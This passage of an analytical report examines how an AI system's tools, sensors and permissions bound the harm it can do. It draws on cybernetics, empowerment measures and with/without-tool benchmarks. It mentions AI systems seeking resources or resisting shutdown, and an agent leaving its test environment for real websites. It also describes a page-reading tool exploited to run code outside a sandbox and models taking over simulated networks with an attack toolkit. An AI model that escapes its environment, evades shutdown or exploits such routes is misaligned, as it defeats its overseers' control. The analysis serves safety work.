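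One reader of *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* imagined a community of human engineers in dolphin bodies and expected them to develop technology eventually. They might pull on seaweed ropes, farm trees along the shore and saw wood with a shark's jaw. A critic replied that they would never get started, because without hands they would need a complicated device to fell a tree, and they would need wood to build the device. Both agree that the engineers could do very little at first, but they disagree about what the engineers could eventually become able to do.

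Evolution might never put an engineer's mind in a dolphin's body, but such a mind would not necessarily be harmless or helpless if something else put it there. Evidence from animals about which minds evolve without hands therefore may not tell us what a mind could do without them.

### Why a restricted AI is not like a dolphin

Evolution rarely pays for a brain that the body cannot use. Suppose that a brain of size $b$ has a cost $C(b)$ in energy and time to mature. Selection favors larger brains until the benefit of a little more brain equals its cost, at a size $b^*$ where

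$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial b}(b^*,h) = C'(b^*).$$

Differentiating with respect to $h$ gives

$$\frac{db^*}{dh} = \frac{\partial^2 V/\partial b\,\partial h}{C''(b^*) - \partial^2 V/\partial b^2}.$$

The denominator is positive when $b^*$ is a stable maximum. So if the hypothesis is right, better hands lead to a larger brain, and an animal whose hands become less useful should evolve a smaller brain.

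No such process adjusts an AI system's intelligence to the affordances it has in use. A developer pays to train a model first and decides afterward what to connect it to. The same model may answer questions in a chat window for one customer and control a browser and a payment account for another. Removing the browser and the account does not make the model less intelligent, so having few tools is not evidence that a system is weak.

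A restricted AI is more like a capable person in a locked room than a dolphin. The person can use their abilities as soon as someone opens the door. A dolphin that grew hands would probably need many generations to evolve the brain tissue to control them well. A language model can often use a new tool as soon as it has a description, because calling a tool only requires writing text. Robot arms are harder to use, and even with software tools, a model may do badly if its training included no practice with anything similar.

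A weaker version of the evolutionary pressure exists in the AI industry. Training is expensive, and companies would spend less on it if nobody could use the results. Wider access to tools probably encourages companies to develop more capable models, much as better hands may have encouraged larger brains. But this pressure acts on the industry as a whole. Developers pay for intelligence because many customers allow models to use many tools, and a customer who allows none still receives that intelligence.

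The locked room may also mislead because a person in one usually wants to get out. The engineer K. Eric Drexler argues that we should not expect AI systems to have such desires by default. Evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, which gave them a drive to preserve themselves. Developers select AI systems for performing tasks useful to people, which need not produce a similar drive.

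Drexler's argument is a good reason not to infer an AI's propensities from those of animals, but it does not show that an AI will stay where its developers put it. Language models learn from text written by people who want to survive and get their way. A system with a long task may also seek resories or try to avoid being shut down, because both would help it finish. If AI systems ever spread by copying themselves, those better at surviving would become more common, which is the kind of selection that Drexler says AI systems now lack.

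Drexler's premise also has a less reassuring consequence. The selection that gave animals a drive to survive also kept their brains in proportion to what their bodies could do. If AI systems escape that selection, there is no reason to expect their intelligence to stay in proportion to their affordances.

The claim that intelligence and affordances increase each other's value does not depend on evolution, so it may hold for AI too. If it does, taking away a tool also reduces how much more harm a system could do if it were more intelligent. But a more intelligent system may also cope better without the tool, as the aye-aye's large brain seems to make up for its awkward fingers. We cannot tell from the animal evidence which effect is stronger in AI systems.

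Animals without hands are another reason not to judge an AI system by its tools alone. Wrasses break shells with their jaws and dolphins draw swimmers' attention to objects, so a list of an animal's limbs would badly understate what it can do. The people who read an AI system's answers can also do more for it than a pod can do for a dolphin. A pod can surround a shoal of fish but cannot light a fire, because none of its members has hands, whereas the people around an AI system have hands, laboratories and bank accounts.

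## How the available actions limit what intelligence can achieve

Under simple assumptions, we can calculate how much intelligence helps a system with few ways to act, which we cannot learn from evidence about animals.

### Choosing among k actions

Suppose that a system must take exactly one of $k$ actions, and that the payoffs of the actions are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A system that knows nothing about the payoffs can only choose at random, so it expects a payoff of 1/2. A perfect chooser always takes the best action. The best payoff is below $x$ only if all $k$ payoffs are, which has probability $x^k$, so a perfect chooser expects

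$$\int_0^1 (1-x^k)\,dx = \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

The most that intelligence can add is therefore

$$G(k)=\frac{k}{k+1}-\frac{1}{2}=\frac{k-1}{2(k+1)}.$$

| Actions available | Perfect chooser expects | Gain over random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

With only one action, a genius and a fool do the same thing.

Most systems choose better than at random but not perfectly. If a system finds the best action with probability $q$ and otherwise picks at random, its expected gain is $q\,G(k)$, so the same increase in $q$ raises the gain more when $k$ is larger. This relationship has the same form as the hypothesis about brains and hands, but it follows from arithmetic and needs no assumption about evolution. In practice, $q$ may fall as $k$ grows, because a longer list is harder to search.

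The same calculation limits how much harm a hostile system can do. Let the payoffs now be benefits to people, and let the system pick the action that is worst for them. The lowest of $k$ payoffs averages $1/(k+1)$, so people lose

$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{k+1}=G(k)$$

compared with a random choice. No system can do worse than this on average, however intelligent it is. In this simple setting, then, the strong claim about limiting affordances is true: for a fixed list of actions, the expected harm has a ceiling that does not depend on the system's capability.

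Unfortunately, removing actions lowers the ceiling on potential harm slowly. Cutting a hundred actions to ten lowers it only from 0.49 to 0.41, or by about a sixth.

Which actions the developer removes matters more than how many. If the developer removes ninety of a hundred actions at random, a hostile system leaves people with an average payoff of 0.09. If the developer removes only the ten worst, the most harmful action left is the eleventh worst, which averages 0.11. People are slightly better protected, and a friendly system can still use the best of the original hundred actions. But the developer has to know which actions are the worst. If the worst one remains, a hostile system can again reduce people's average payoff to about 0.01.

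### Ashby's law of requisite variety

So far the system has made a single choice in a fixed situation. A system that pursues a goal over time also has to respond to events along the way. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby studied this problem as part of cybernetics, the general study of regulation in machines, animals and societies. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he set out the law of requisite variety, now the field's best-known result.

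The variety of a set is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable things in it, so eight possibilities have a variety of three bits. Let $V_D$ be the variety of the disturbances that a regulator faces, $V_R$ the variety of its responses and $V_O$ the variety of the outcomes. The law is

$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R.$$

Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015), in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*, use driving to illustrate this limit. A driver has to brake if someone steps into the road and switch on the wipers if it starts to rain. A driver whose car has too few controls cannot stay safe in every situation.

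The law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances produces two different outcomes, as Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains. Suppose there are eight disturbances and two responses. Each response can turn at most one disturbance into any particular outcome, so at most two disturbances can end in the same outcome. The eight disturbances must therefore produce at least four outcomes, however intelligent the regulator is. In bits, the variety of the outcomes is at least three (for the disturbances) minus one (for the responses), or two. Ashby summarized the law as "only variety can destroy variety," which the Cybernetics Society includes in a collection of aphorisms.

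When an AI system tries to bring about a particular harmful outcome and people try to stop it, the system is the regulator and people's countermeasures are the disturbances. If the system has only a few actions, it cannot overcome every countermeasure, however well it chooses. We can also treat the people as the regulator and the AI's actions as the disturbances. Then a system with fewer actions is easier to oversee, because people need fewer different responses to keep it under control.

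The law's assumption often fails, however, because one response can handle many disturbances. A driver can avoid hitting a pedestrian, a fallen tree or a stopped truck by braking. Shutting down an AI system likewise stops many kinds of misbehavior. Principia Cybernetica Web's version of the law therefore subtracts another term for buffering, the variety that the surroundings absorb without the regulator acting. But buffering can also help a hostile system. Poison in a reservoir stays poisonous in most weather, so a system that has put it there needs few further responses. Girolami and colleagues also note that the number of states a regulator can reach matters less than whether it can reach its target states.

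Having enough responses is not sufficient either, since the regulator must match them to the disturbances. To include this, Girolami and colleagues restate the law in terms of entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information $I(R;D)$ is the amount by which learning the response $R$ reduces uncertainty about the disturbance $D$. With $H$ for entropy, the law becomes

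$$H(O)\ge H(D)-I(R;D).$$

A blindfolded driver has all the usual controls, but $I(R;D)$ is zero because the driver's responses don't depend on what is on the road. *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (Ashby, 1958) links the law to Claude Shannon's theorem about how much error a correction channel can remove from a message.

### What information adds to control

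In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, calculated how much a controller can gain from observing the thing it controls. Let $X$ be the state of that thing beforehand, $X'$ its state afterward and $C$ the controller's choice of action. An open-loop controller acts blindly, so $I(X;C)=0$. A closed-loop controller observes the state first and bases its choice on what it observes. Touchette and Lloyd proved that

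$$H(X)-H(X')\le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}+I(X;C).$$

The left side is the uncertainty the controller removes. The term $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ is the most that any of its actions could remove without observing the system, from any distribution of starting states. So each bit of information the controller gathers lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty.

Their example is a controller that can flip a binary digit or leave it alone. The digit is equally likely to start as 0 or 1, so flipping it blindly does not reduce the uncertainty. With a perfect sensor, the controller can flip the digit only when it is 1, so it always ends as 0. The controller has then gathered one bit of information and removed one bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong 11 percent of the time, it supplies about half a bit of information, and the controller removes about half a bit of uncertainty.

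The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* treats a closed-loop controller as a collection of blind ones. Once the controller has made an observation, it acts blindly on the states that the observation has left open. On average, those states have entropy $H(X|C)$, and the action can lower this by at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$. Someone who does not know which action the controller took cannot be less uncertain about the result than someone who does. Therefore

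$$H(X')\ge H(X|C)-\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}.$$

Subtracting both sides from $H(X)$ gives the theorem, because $H(X)-H(X|C)$ is the mutual information.

The theorem helps show what a developer gains by limiting an AI system's sensors, meaning anything through which it learns about its surroundings, such as a search tool or access to files. To empty a particular bank account, a system has to know which account it is and how to get in. Without sensors, it can rely only on what it already knows and on actions that work without such information. Some of those actions are harmful. A command that erases a disk works whatever the disk contains, so keeping the system from reading the files does not protect them from being erased.

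Limiting actuators can remove those blind actions, which lowers $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$. It can also make information useless. If the controller in the example can no longer flip the digit, even a perfect sensor will not help. The theorem gives only an upper limit, and a controller without suitable actions will not reach it.

A system's intelligence affects how much of its sensors' information it uses to choose an action. In the theorem, $I(X;C)$ is the mutual information between the state and the chosen action, so it is low for a system that misreads its data, even if the data are excellent. A more intelligent system can infer more from the same data, but it cannot extract information that its sensors did not collect. However, a well-trained model may need little new information because it has already learned how a typical server or bank works, and removing its search tool does not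 remove that knowledge.

The theorem also does not account for whether an outcome is good or bad. A controller that always sets the digit to 1 removes as much uncertainty as one that always sets it to 0.

### Empowerment

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to introduce a measure of how many options an agent has, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005. An agent's empowerment in a state $s$ is

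$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;O\mid s),$$

where $A$ is an action or a sequence of actions and $O$ is what the agent observes afterward. The maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities to the actions. Empowerment is therefore the most information, in bits, that the agent's actions can carry into its later observations. It measures what the agent could do, whether or not the agent does it.

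If the result of each action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. For example, a robot on a three-by-three grid can stay where it is or move up, down, left or right at each step, and it stays put if it hits a wall. From the center, one action can take it to any of five squares, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5$, or 2.3 bits. From a corner, it can reach only three squares, so its empowerment is 1.6 bits.

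In two steps, the robot can reach all nine squares from the center, so its two-step empowerment there is 3.2 bits. There are 25 sequences of two actions, which would give 4.6 bits if each ended on a different square, but many of them end on the same square. If the developer removes the "up" action, the robot's one-step empowerment in the center falls from 2.3 bits to 2.

Now suppose the robot keeps all its actions but can see only which column it is in. Its one-step empowerment in the center falls to 1.6 bits because it can tell only three results apart, although it can still reach the same five squares. So empowerment can understate an agent's effect on the world. An AI system that sends harmful emails and never sees the replies has little empowerment by this measure, even though the emails reach people.

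In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) treat other agents' actions as noise, which lowers an agent's empowerment by making the results of its own actions harder to predict.

Empowerment also depends on how often an agent can act. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) notes that an agent choosing among $k$ actions at each of $T$ steps has at most $T\log_2 k$ bits of empowerment. One choice from ten gives at most 3.3 bits. Thirty yes-or-no answers give up to 30 bits, because there are $2^{30}$ (about a billion) possible sequences. A system that can only answer yes or no may therefore have more influence than one that uses a large set of tools once, so people who want a safe oracle must limit the number of its answers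 as well as their length. The system reaches the 30-bit maximum only if every sequence leads to a result it can tell apart from the others.

The value of having a billion options depends on how the payoffs are distributed. When payoffs lie evenly between 0 and 1, a perfect chooser gains an average of 0.41 over a random choice with ten options and just under 0.5 with a billion, so the extra options hardly matter. If payoffs instead follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, they have no upper limit, and very large ones are rare but possible. The best of $k$ payoffs then averages $1+\frac12+\cdots+\frac1k$, which is about 2.9 for ten options and 21 for a billion. Likewise, if the worst possible outcomes are rare and extreme, a larger action space gives a capable hostile system many more chances to find one.

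### Estimates for language-model agents

Nobody can list every action available to an agent that writes free text, or everything it might later observe. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, therefore used records of agents at work to estimate a related quantity, which they call effective empowerment. It is the average mutual information between an agent's action and the state of its surroundings a random number of steps later, based on the agent's actual behavior rather than the maximum over all possible behavior. An agent with many tools that it never uses could have high empowerment but low effective empowerment.

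The estimator, EELMA, turns each piece of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then learns to pick out from a set of alternatives the observation that actually came later, both with and without the agent's action as input. If including the action makes the right observation easier to pick out, the action probably influenced what happened.

Song and colleagues first tried this on two text games for which they could also calculate the value directly. In Gridworld, an agent moves around a small grid containing boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, it moves disks between three rods without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Across versions of these games, the rank correlation between their estimates and the direct calculations ranged from 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings. An agent trapped among immovable boxes had very little effective empowerment. An agent with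 an open route had more, and an agent that could push the boxes had even more.

The agents' reasoning also mattered. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The rules still allowed the same moves, but the agents made less use of them, much as a system with a low $q$ gains little from a long list of actions.

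Song and colleagues then tested agents on WebArena, a set of realistic copies of websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding a product's price range. They compared GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3 from OpenAI and a version of Qwen2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba, using a task reward that is higher when an agent succeeds in fewer steps. On three of the four kinds of site, effective empowerment and reward were closely related, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the shopping site they showed no clear relationship, perhaps because those tasks depend more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. With all four kinds of site pooled, the correlation was only 0.39. The OpenAI models completed just 5 to 17 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and site, so the results may not apply to today's much stronger agents.

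In the last test, Song and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, in which agents use tools to serve customers. On airline tasks, the larger models had higher effective empowerment and higher reward. On retail tasks, the smaller models had higher effective empowerment, although all three models failed at least 93 percent of the time. The smaller models made up invalid tool calls that produced many different error messages, and the estimator counted this variety as influence.

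Similarly, in about 40 percent of its attempts on WebArena's copy of Reddit, Qwen left the copy for outside websites, including the real Reddit. It did badly at its tasks, but its estimated empowerment stayed fairly high because it was reaching so many different pages. This weakens the estimate as a measure of usefulness, but it is a reason to use the estimate for safety monitoring, because an agent that leaves its test environment has gained affordances that its developers did not intend.

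The estimator also relies on approximations that can be biased when data are scarce, and it sometimes gives negative values, which are impossible for true mutual information. Song and colleagues add that empowerment leaves out influence on other agents' beliefs and decisions. This is a serious gap for AI systems, since much of what a chatbot can do depends on what its readers come to believe. A low value also does not show that an agent was incapable of more, because the estimate reflects only what the agent did. The agent may have had no reason to use its affordances, or chosen not to.

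### Stakes, amplification and new actions

Bits measure how many different things an agent can bring about, but not how much any of them matters. If a military commander asks an AI system whether enemy missiles are on the way, the answer is only one bit, but a wrong answer could start a war. A system that picks a website's color from a thousand shades has about ten bits and can do almost no harm.

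Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a more precise example. A person has three steps to use one of two control panels. The first has seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives eight options each time and nine bits in all. The second panel lets the person achieve any of four goals but provides only 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximized the person's empowerment would choose the useless panel. A developer who judged restrictions by the number of bits they remove could make a similar mistake by disconnecting many harmless switches and leaving a dangerous one in place.

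Empowerment can be a poor guide even without a panel of useless switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal. They ranked the states in each environment by empowerment and by a score based on the agent's chances of achieving each goal. The average rank correlation was 0.58, so the two rankings often disagreed.

A small action can also have a large effect if the surroundings amplify it. Touchette and Lloyd studied this in a chaotic system, the logistic map,

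$$x_{n+1}=r\,x_n(1-x_n),$$

where tiny differences in $x$ soon grow into large ones. Their controller could change $r$ only slightly, by about 2 percent in one simulation. Yet by measuring $x$ at each step and adjusting $r$ accordingly, it held $x$ close to a point from which the system would normally have wandered off. When they switched the controller off, the chaos returned at once.

In a system like this, weakening the actuator may do little to prevent control. Limiting the sensor works better. In that simulation's setting, the theorem implies that the controller cannot keep $x$ within a range narrower than about 1.5 times the precision of its measurements, so a sensor ten times coarser makes the narrowest possible range ten times wider. But a controller with no sensor could still disturb the system in ways that nobody can predict, which is enough to cause some kinds of harm.

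Finally, the calculations assume a fixed list of actions, but some actions add to the list. Suppose a system has ten actions, and one of them makes 10,000 more available at the next step. Two steps then allow 10,100 possible sequences, or 13.3 bits, compared with 100 sequences, or 6.6 bits, if the list stayed fixed. A developer who counts only the actions available now measures the system's contextual capabilities and may miss most of its reachable ones.

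Song and colleagues ran a small test of this by removing the automatic login from WebArena's site for shop administrators. Before starting its task, an agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. When GPT-4o could remember its previous step, it logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. The estimated empowerment of typing valid login details averaged 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 bits for invalid ones. They suggest that developers could use jumps in estimated empowerment to spot agents gaining access, without listing every way of gaining it in advance.

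GPT-4o-mini had the same browser and pages, but it failed to log in on all 182 attempts. Both models started with the same list of actions, but only the more capable one could add to it.

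## What tools add to a model's abilities

Researchers can measure how much tools matter by keeping the model the same and changing only its tools. In tests from 2025 and 2026, tools raised some models' scores by more than 50 percentage points, made almost no difference to others, and lowered one model's score by 17 points.

### Three kinds of tools

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts tools into three classes, following a scheme from CAISI, a US government center that tests AI. Perception tools, such as web search and database queries, read data. Reasoning tools, such as calculators, simulations and memory, help analyze it. Action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file, sending an email, making a payment, placing a phone call or moving a robot arm.

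Only action tools widen the range of harm that a system can do directly, without anyone acting on its answers. A model with a search engine and a calculator can mislead the person it is talking to, but it cannot delete that person's files. In the earlier formula $q\,G(k)$, perception and reasoning tools raise $q$, the chance of finding the best action, while action tools raise $k$, the number of actions. With ten actions, raising $q$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the gain from 0.20 to 0.37, so perception and reasoning tools matter a great deal once a system can act. For example, a hostile system with a payment tool can steal more if it can also look up which accounts hold money.

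The classes overlap in practice. Stein counts running code as an action, but a code interpreter in a well-sealed sandbox can do little more than calculate. A web search is a form of perception, but it also sends a query out of the system, and that query can contain private data. Anthropic found a more serious case in 2026, while testing a web-page reader that accepted any address the model wrote. A model could use such addresses to pass its own code to public web services, which would run the code outside the sandbox and make arbitrary web requests. For a later test, Anthropic limited the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as those in search results.

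### The same model with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model scored 56.3 percent with reasoning alone and 64.7 percent with web search, page reading and code execution. Both tests had a limit of a million tokens (words or parts of words). Because the model got search and code execution together, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from finding information and how much from running code.

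Search can also lead a model to the exam's published answers. Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss the exam and has another model check the transcripts for cheating. The effect of cheating on scores seems to be small. Anthropic (2026) lowered the score of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 53.1 to 53.0 percent after a better detector found three more cases.

On 49 problems from recent mathematics research, tools raised Opus 5's score only from 90.8 to 91.3 percent, a gain of a quarter of one problem. They made a far bigger difference on two tasks with pictures. One is reading specialized charts, such as wind roses and contour maps, and the other is writing code that reproduces an industrial part from pictures of it, scored by how much the reproduced shape overlaps the original. For both, the model could run code and crop the images. It had similar tools for a third task, answering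 questions about long professional documents.

| Score without tools → with tools | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts (% correct) | 17.0 → 75.0 | 36.0 → 85.2 | 29.6 → 83.0 |
| Industrial parts (overlap, from 0 to 1) | 0.277 → 0.521 | 0.378 → 0.678 | 0.366 → 0.821 |
| Documents (% of criteria met) | 77.5 → 84.8 | 81.8 → 87.3 | 83.4 → 85.5 |

Models use the tools here mostly to compute and check. A model can enlarge a crowded corner of a chart, or render the part it has just written and compare it with the original. Opus 5 scored much higher on charts and parts with tools than without them at the same or lower cost, so extra thinking time does not explain the gains. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were almost equal at reproducing parts without tools, so an evaluator who tested them only that way would have missed that Opus 5 was much better when both had tools.

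A tool can also make a model worse. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a chemistry simulator. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI gained between 15.0 and 41.5 points with the simulator. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview fell from 40.5 to 23.5 percent because it often got stuck and gave no answer. When it no longer had to navigate the simulator's output, it scored 47.0 percent.

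Even when an agent uses a tool and succeeds, the tool may not be the reason. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) compared agents trained to use tools on images with versions that could not run any. The versions without tools often did nearly as well and occasionally did better. Many tool calls only confirmed an answer that the model could reach anyway. A score with tools is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the score without them.

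*How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) tested small models on finding the functions in a program that were relevant to a reported problem. All of them could search the program's text, and some also had tools that describe how the code is organized. In a placebo condition, those extra tools returned random output. The gain from the working tools came from the information they provided, not from having more tools, and the random output made two of the smallest models worse.

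The wording of the instructions can also change the result. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) recommends repeating a comparison with several wordings, reporting how often each model calls its tools, and adding a run in which the tester gives the model the tool's results. If a model does consistently well when given the results but not when it has to call the tool itself, its weakness is in obtaining the information. Most published comparisons lack these checks, so a difference of a point or two means little.

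### Tests of dangerous abilities

The clearest comparison of a dangerous ability with and without tools comes from hacking. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University tested six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers each. They built a toolkit called Incalmo, which translates a model's plan of attack into exact computer commands. With Incalmo, models completely took over five of the networks and partly took over four. Without it, no model completed an attack, and only one stole even a single file.

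The results show that a model can look nearly harmless in a test because it lacks a suitable tool. They don't show how much a toolkit like Incalmo would help against a real network, because the simulated networks had no active defenses and the researchers built some of it with these scenarios in mind.

Most other evaluations give only one side of the comparison. OpenAI rates the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, as "Critical," meaning that with "the right tools and access" it can attack many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. That rating describes the model's absolute capability but doesn't show how much of it would remain with poorer tools. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the model beat all earlier ones on three of four biology knowledge tests and also did well at tasks for agents, such as designing proteins. Because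 these are different tasks, the difference between the scores would not show the effect of the tools. Trials with human volunteers measure how much a model helps a person, which is a separate question.

Reports of real misuse give some idea of how much action tools matter. In most of the malicious operations described in Anthropic's September threat report (Anthropic, 2026), AI carried out or coordinated the work instead of just answering questions, though people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. According to Anthropic, every phase of an earlier espionage campaign depended on the model's access to software tools, along with its intelligence and its ability to work with little supervision. These cases may not be typical, because one company detected them and chose to publish them, and attackers who only asked a chatbot for advice would be harder to notice.

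### Does the gain shrink as models improve?

A stronger model may do unaided what a weaker one needs a tool for. It may also use the tool better. Let $N$ be the share of tasks that a model solves without the tool. Let $u$ be the share of its failures that the tool turns into successes, and $l$ the share of its successes that the tool turns into failures. The gain from the tool is then

$$(1-N)\,u - N\,l.$$

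As models improve, $N$ rises, which leaves fewer failures to fix. But $u$ should also rise and $l$ should fall, so the gain can grow or shrink.

The gain from tools has mostly shrunk on Humanity's Last Exam. In the table below, the Opus 4.8 scores come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card, and the Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scores come from its September card. The Opus 4.6 score without tools comes from Powerdrill, a software vendor. DeepSeek's scores come from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, which copies them from DeepSeek's page.

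| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Gain as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0 | 53.0 | 13.0 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 6.0 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 | 10% |

The last column divides the gain by $1-N$ because better models have fewer failures left to fix. The trend remains, but the comparison is rough. DeepSeek does not describe its tools, and Fable 5.1 had the page-reading tool that Anthropic had restricted, which may have lowered its score. Opus 5 gained 8.4 points in July and 7.0 in September, so the smaller differences between models could easily be noise.

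Tools also helped less as size increased among the small coding models. Even so, a 4-billion-parameter model with the extra tools did not match a 32-billion-parameter model without them. In *JFinBench* (2026), 12 models took Japanese financial certification exams with and without a terminal and web access. All of them did better with tools, and GLM 5.3 Flash gained the most, at 29.9 points. The ranking of the models barely changed (rank correlation 0.87), and the same three models scored highest. *JFinBench* suggests that a model that already knows more is better at deciding what to look up.

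The chemistry simulator had the opposite effect. Claude Opus gained 41.5 points and GPT-5.4 gained 37.5, while the older GPT-5.1 gained 15.0 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview lost points. By the formula above, Gemini with the tool must have failed at least 42 percent of the questions it could answer without it. On industrial parts, the gain also grew, from 0.244 for Opus 4.8 to 0.455 for Opus 5. On charts, the gain fell from 58.0 to 53.4 points between the same two models, but it rose from 70 to 76 percent as a share of the questions each model failed without the tool.

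A plausible explanation is that these tools make up for different weaknesses. A search tool supplies facts, and a stronger model has already learned more of them. A simulator performs calculations too long for any of these models to do reliably in text, so stronger models still need it, and they make better use of it. If so, taking away a search tool will limit models less as they improve, while taking away a simulator may limit them more.

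A model with no tools for taking actions cannot act, however skilled it is, but a stronger model can manage with a more general tool in place of a specialized one. Earlier models needed the custom toolkit to attack the simulated networks. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) reports that by early 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could steal all the personal records in a simulation of the 2017 Equifax breach using only a Bash shell, a standard program for typing commands to a computer. Anthropic adds that the model succeeded in two of five attempts, and that without the toolkit it still made no meaningful progress on five of nine networks. Withholding the toolkit therefore still gave some protection, though less than before.

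The evidence has large gaps. Most of the paired scores for leading models come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and none of them isolates the effect of memory. A comparison for computer use would be trivial, because a model without a mouse and keyboard scores zero on a test of using them. Nobody has published a series of scores for models released over several years and tested with the same tools and budget. Such a series for dangerous abilities would be the most useful for deciding which tools to withhold.

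### How many tools agents now have

Developers have quickly published many more tools for AI agents. Stein counted tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A developer packages one or more tools in a small program called an MCP server. Stein searched public repositories and found 177,436 tools on 19,388 servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. In January 2025, there were about 4,900 tools.

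Perception tools, which mostly give access to a single source of data, make up half of the published tools, and action tools make up 36 percent. But action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads over the 16 months, and from 21 to 71 percent among servers from registered companies. General-purpose tools, which let an agent control a browser or a whole computer, made up only 14 percent of published tools but rose from 41 to 50 percent of downloads, and 94 percent of those downloads included the ability to act.

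Most action tools support work with moderate stakes, such as administering computer systems. Medical tools, for example, help process images but do not authorize prescriptions. Finance is the main exception. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

AI systems increasingly help to write the tools as well. The share of new servers showing signs of AI assistance rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026. Stein looked for labels that coding agents leave in a project's records, so unlabeled help went uncounted. One label was enough to count a server as AI-assisted, so the figures do not show how much of each server AI wrote, and people may have planned all of them. If agents start making tools for themselves as they need them, many of those tools will never appear in a public repository.

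### What download counts cannot show

Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers. A download shows only that someone installed a server, and an agent may never have called its tools. Someone who sets up a new virtual machine each day may download the same server every time, while a company that keeps its own copy may use it constantly without adding to the count. The figures also omit remote servers and connectors built into chatbots. Stein warns that they may mostly reflect developers' experiments rather than agents' routine work.

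The method of counting affects the shares too. Stein assumed that each installation of a server meant one use of every tool on it. A browser server with twenty action tools therefore adds twenty uses, even if the agent only clicks links. A few popular servers like this could raise the share of action tools considerably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools, and human experts agreed with its choice of class 81 percent of the time and with its judgment of whether a server was general-purpose 72 percent of the time. These errors probably affect the trend less than they affect any single month's figure.

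The number of tools an agent has also doesn't measure its action space, as the estimates of empowerment suggest. An agent with one browser can reach most of what thousands of separate tools offer, including shops, banks and email. A developer can tell roughly what an agent could do with a tool for sending cryptocurrency, but a download of a browser tool shows only that the agent could visit websites, where the same clicks might book a train ticket or empty a bank account.

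## Restricting tools, permissions and network access

Computer scientists worked out how to limit what a program can access long before language models were given tools. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." This rule, the principle of least privilege, mainly limits the damage from accidents and errors. It helps even when nobody predicted the error, which makes it attractive for AI systems, whose failures are hard to predict.

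Saltzer and Schroeder listed seven other principles, several of which matter for AI agents too. A system should refuse access unless someone has explicitly allowed it, so that anything nobody thought about stays forbidden. It should check every access, not only the first. Where possible, a sensitive action should need two keys, held by different people. Protection should be easy to use, or people will apply it wrongly.

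Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. A payroll program does the same thing every month, so an administrator can work out once which permissions it needs. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the minimum permissions it needs change from task to task. Google therefore proposes that an agent's permissions should match its current task and what the user wants from it. But if the agent's own model decides which task it is on, anyone who can mislead the model can also widen the agent's access.

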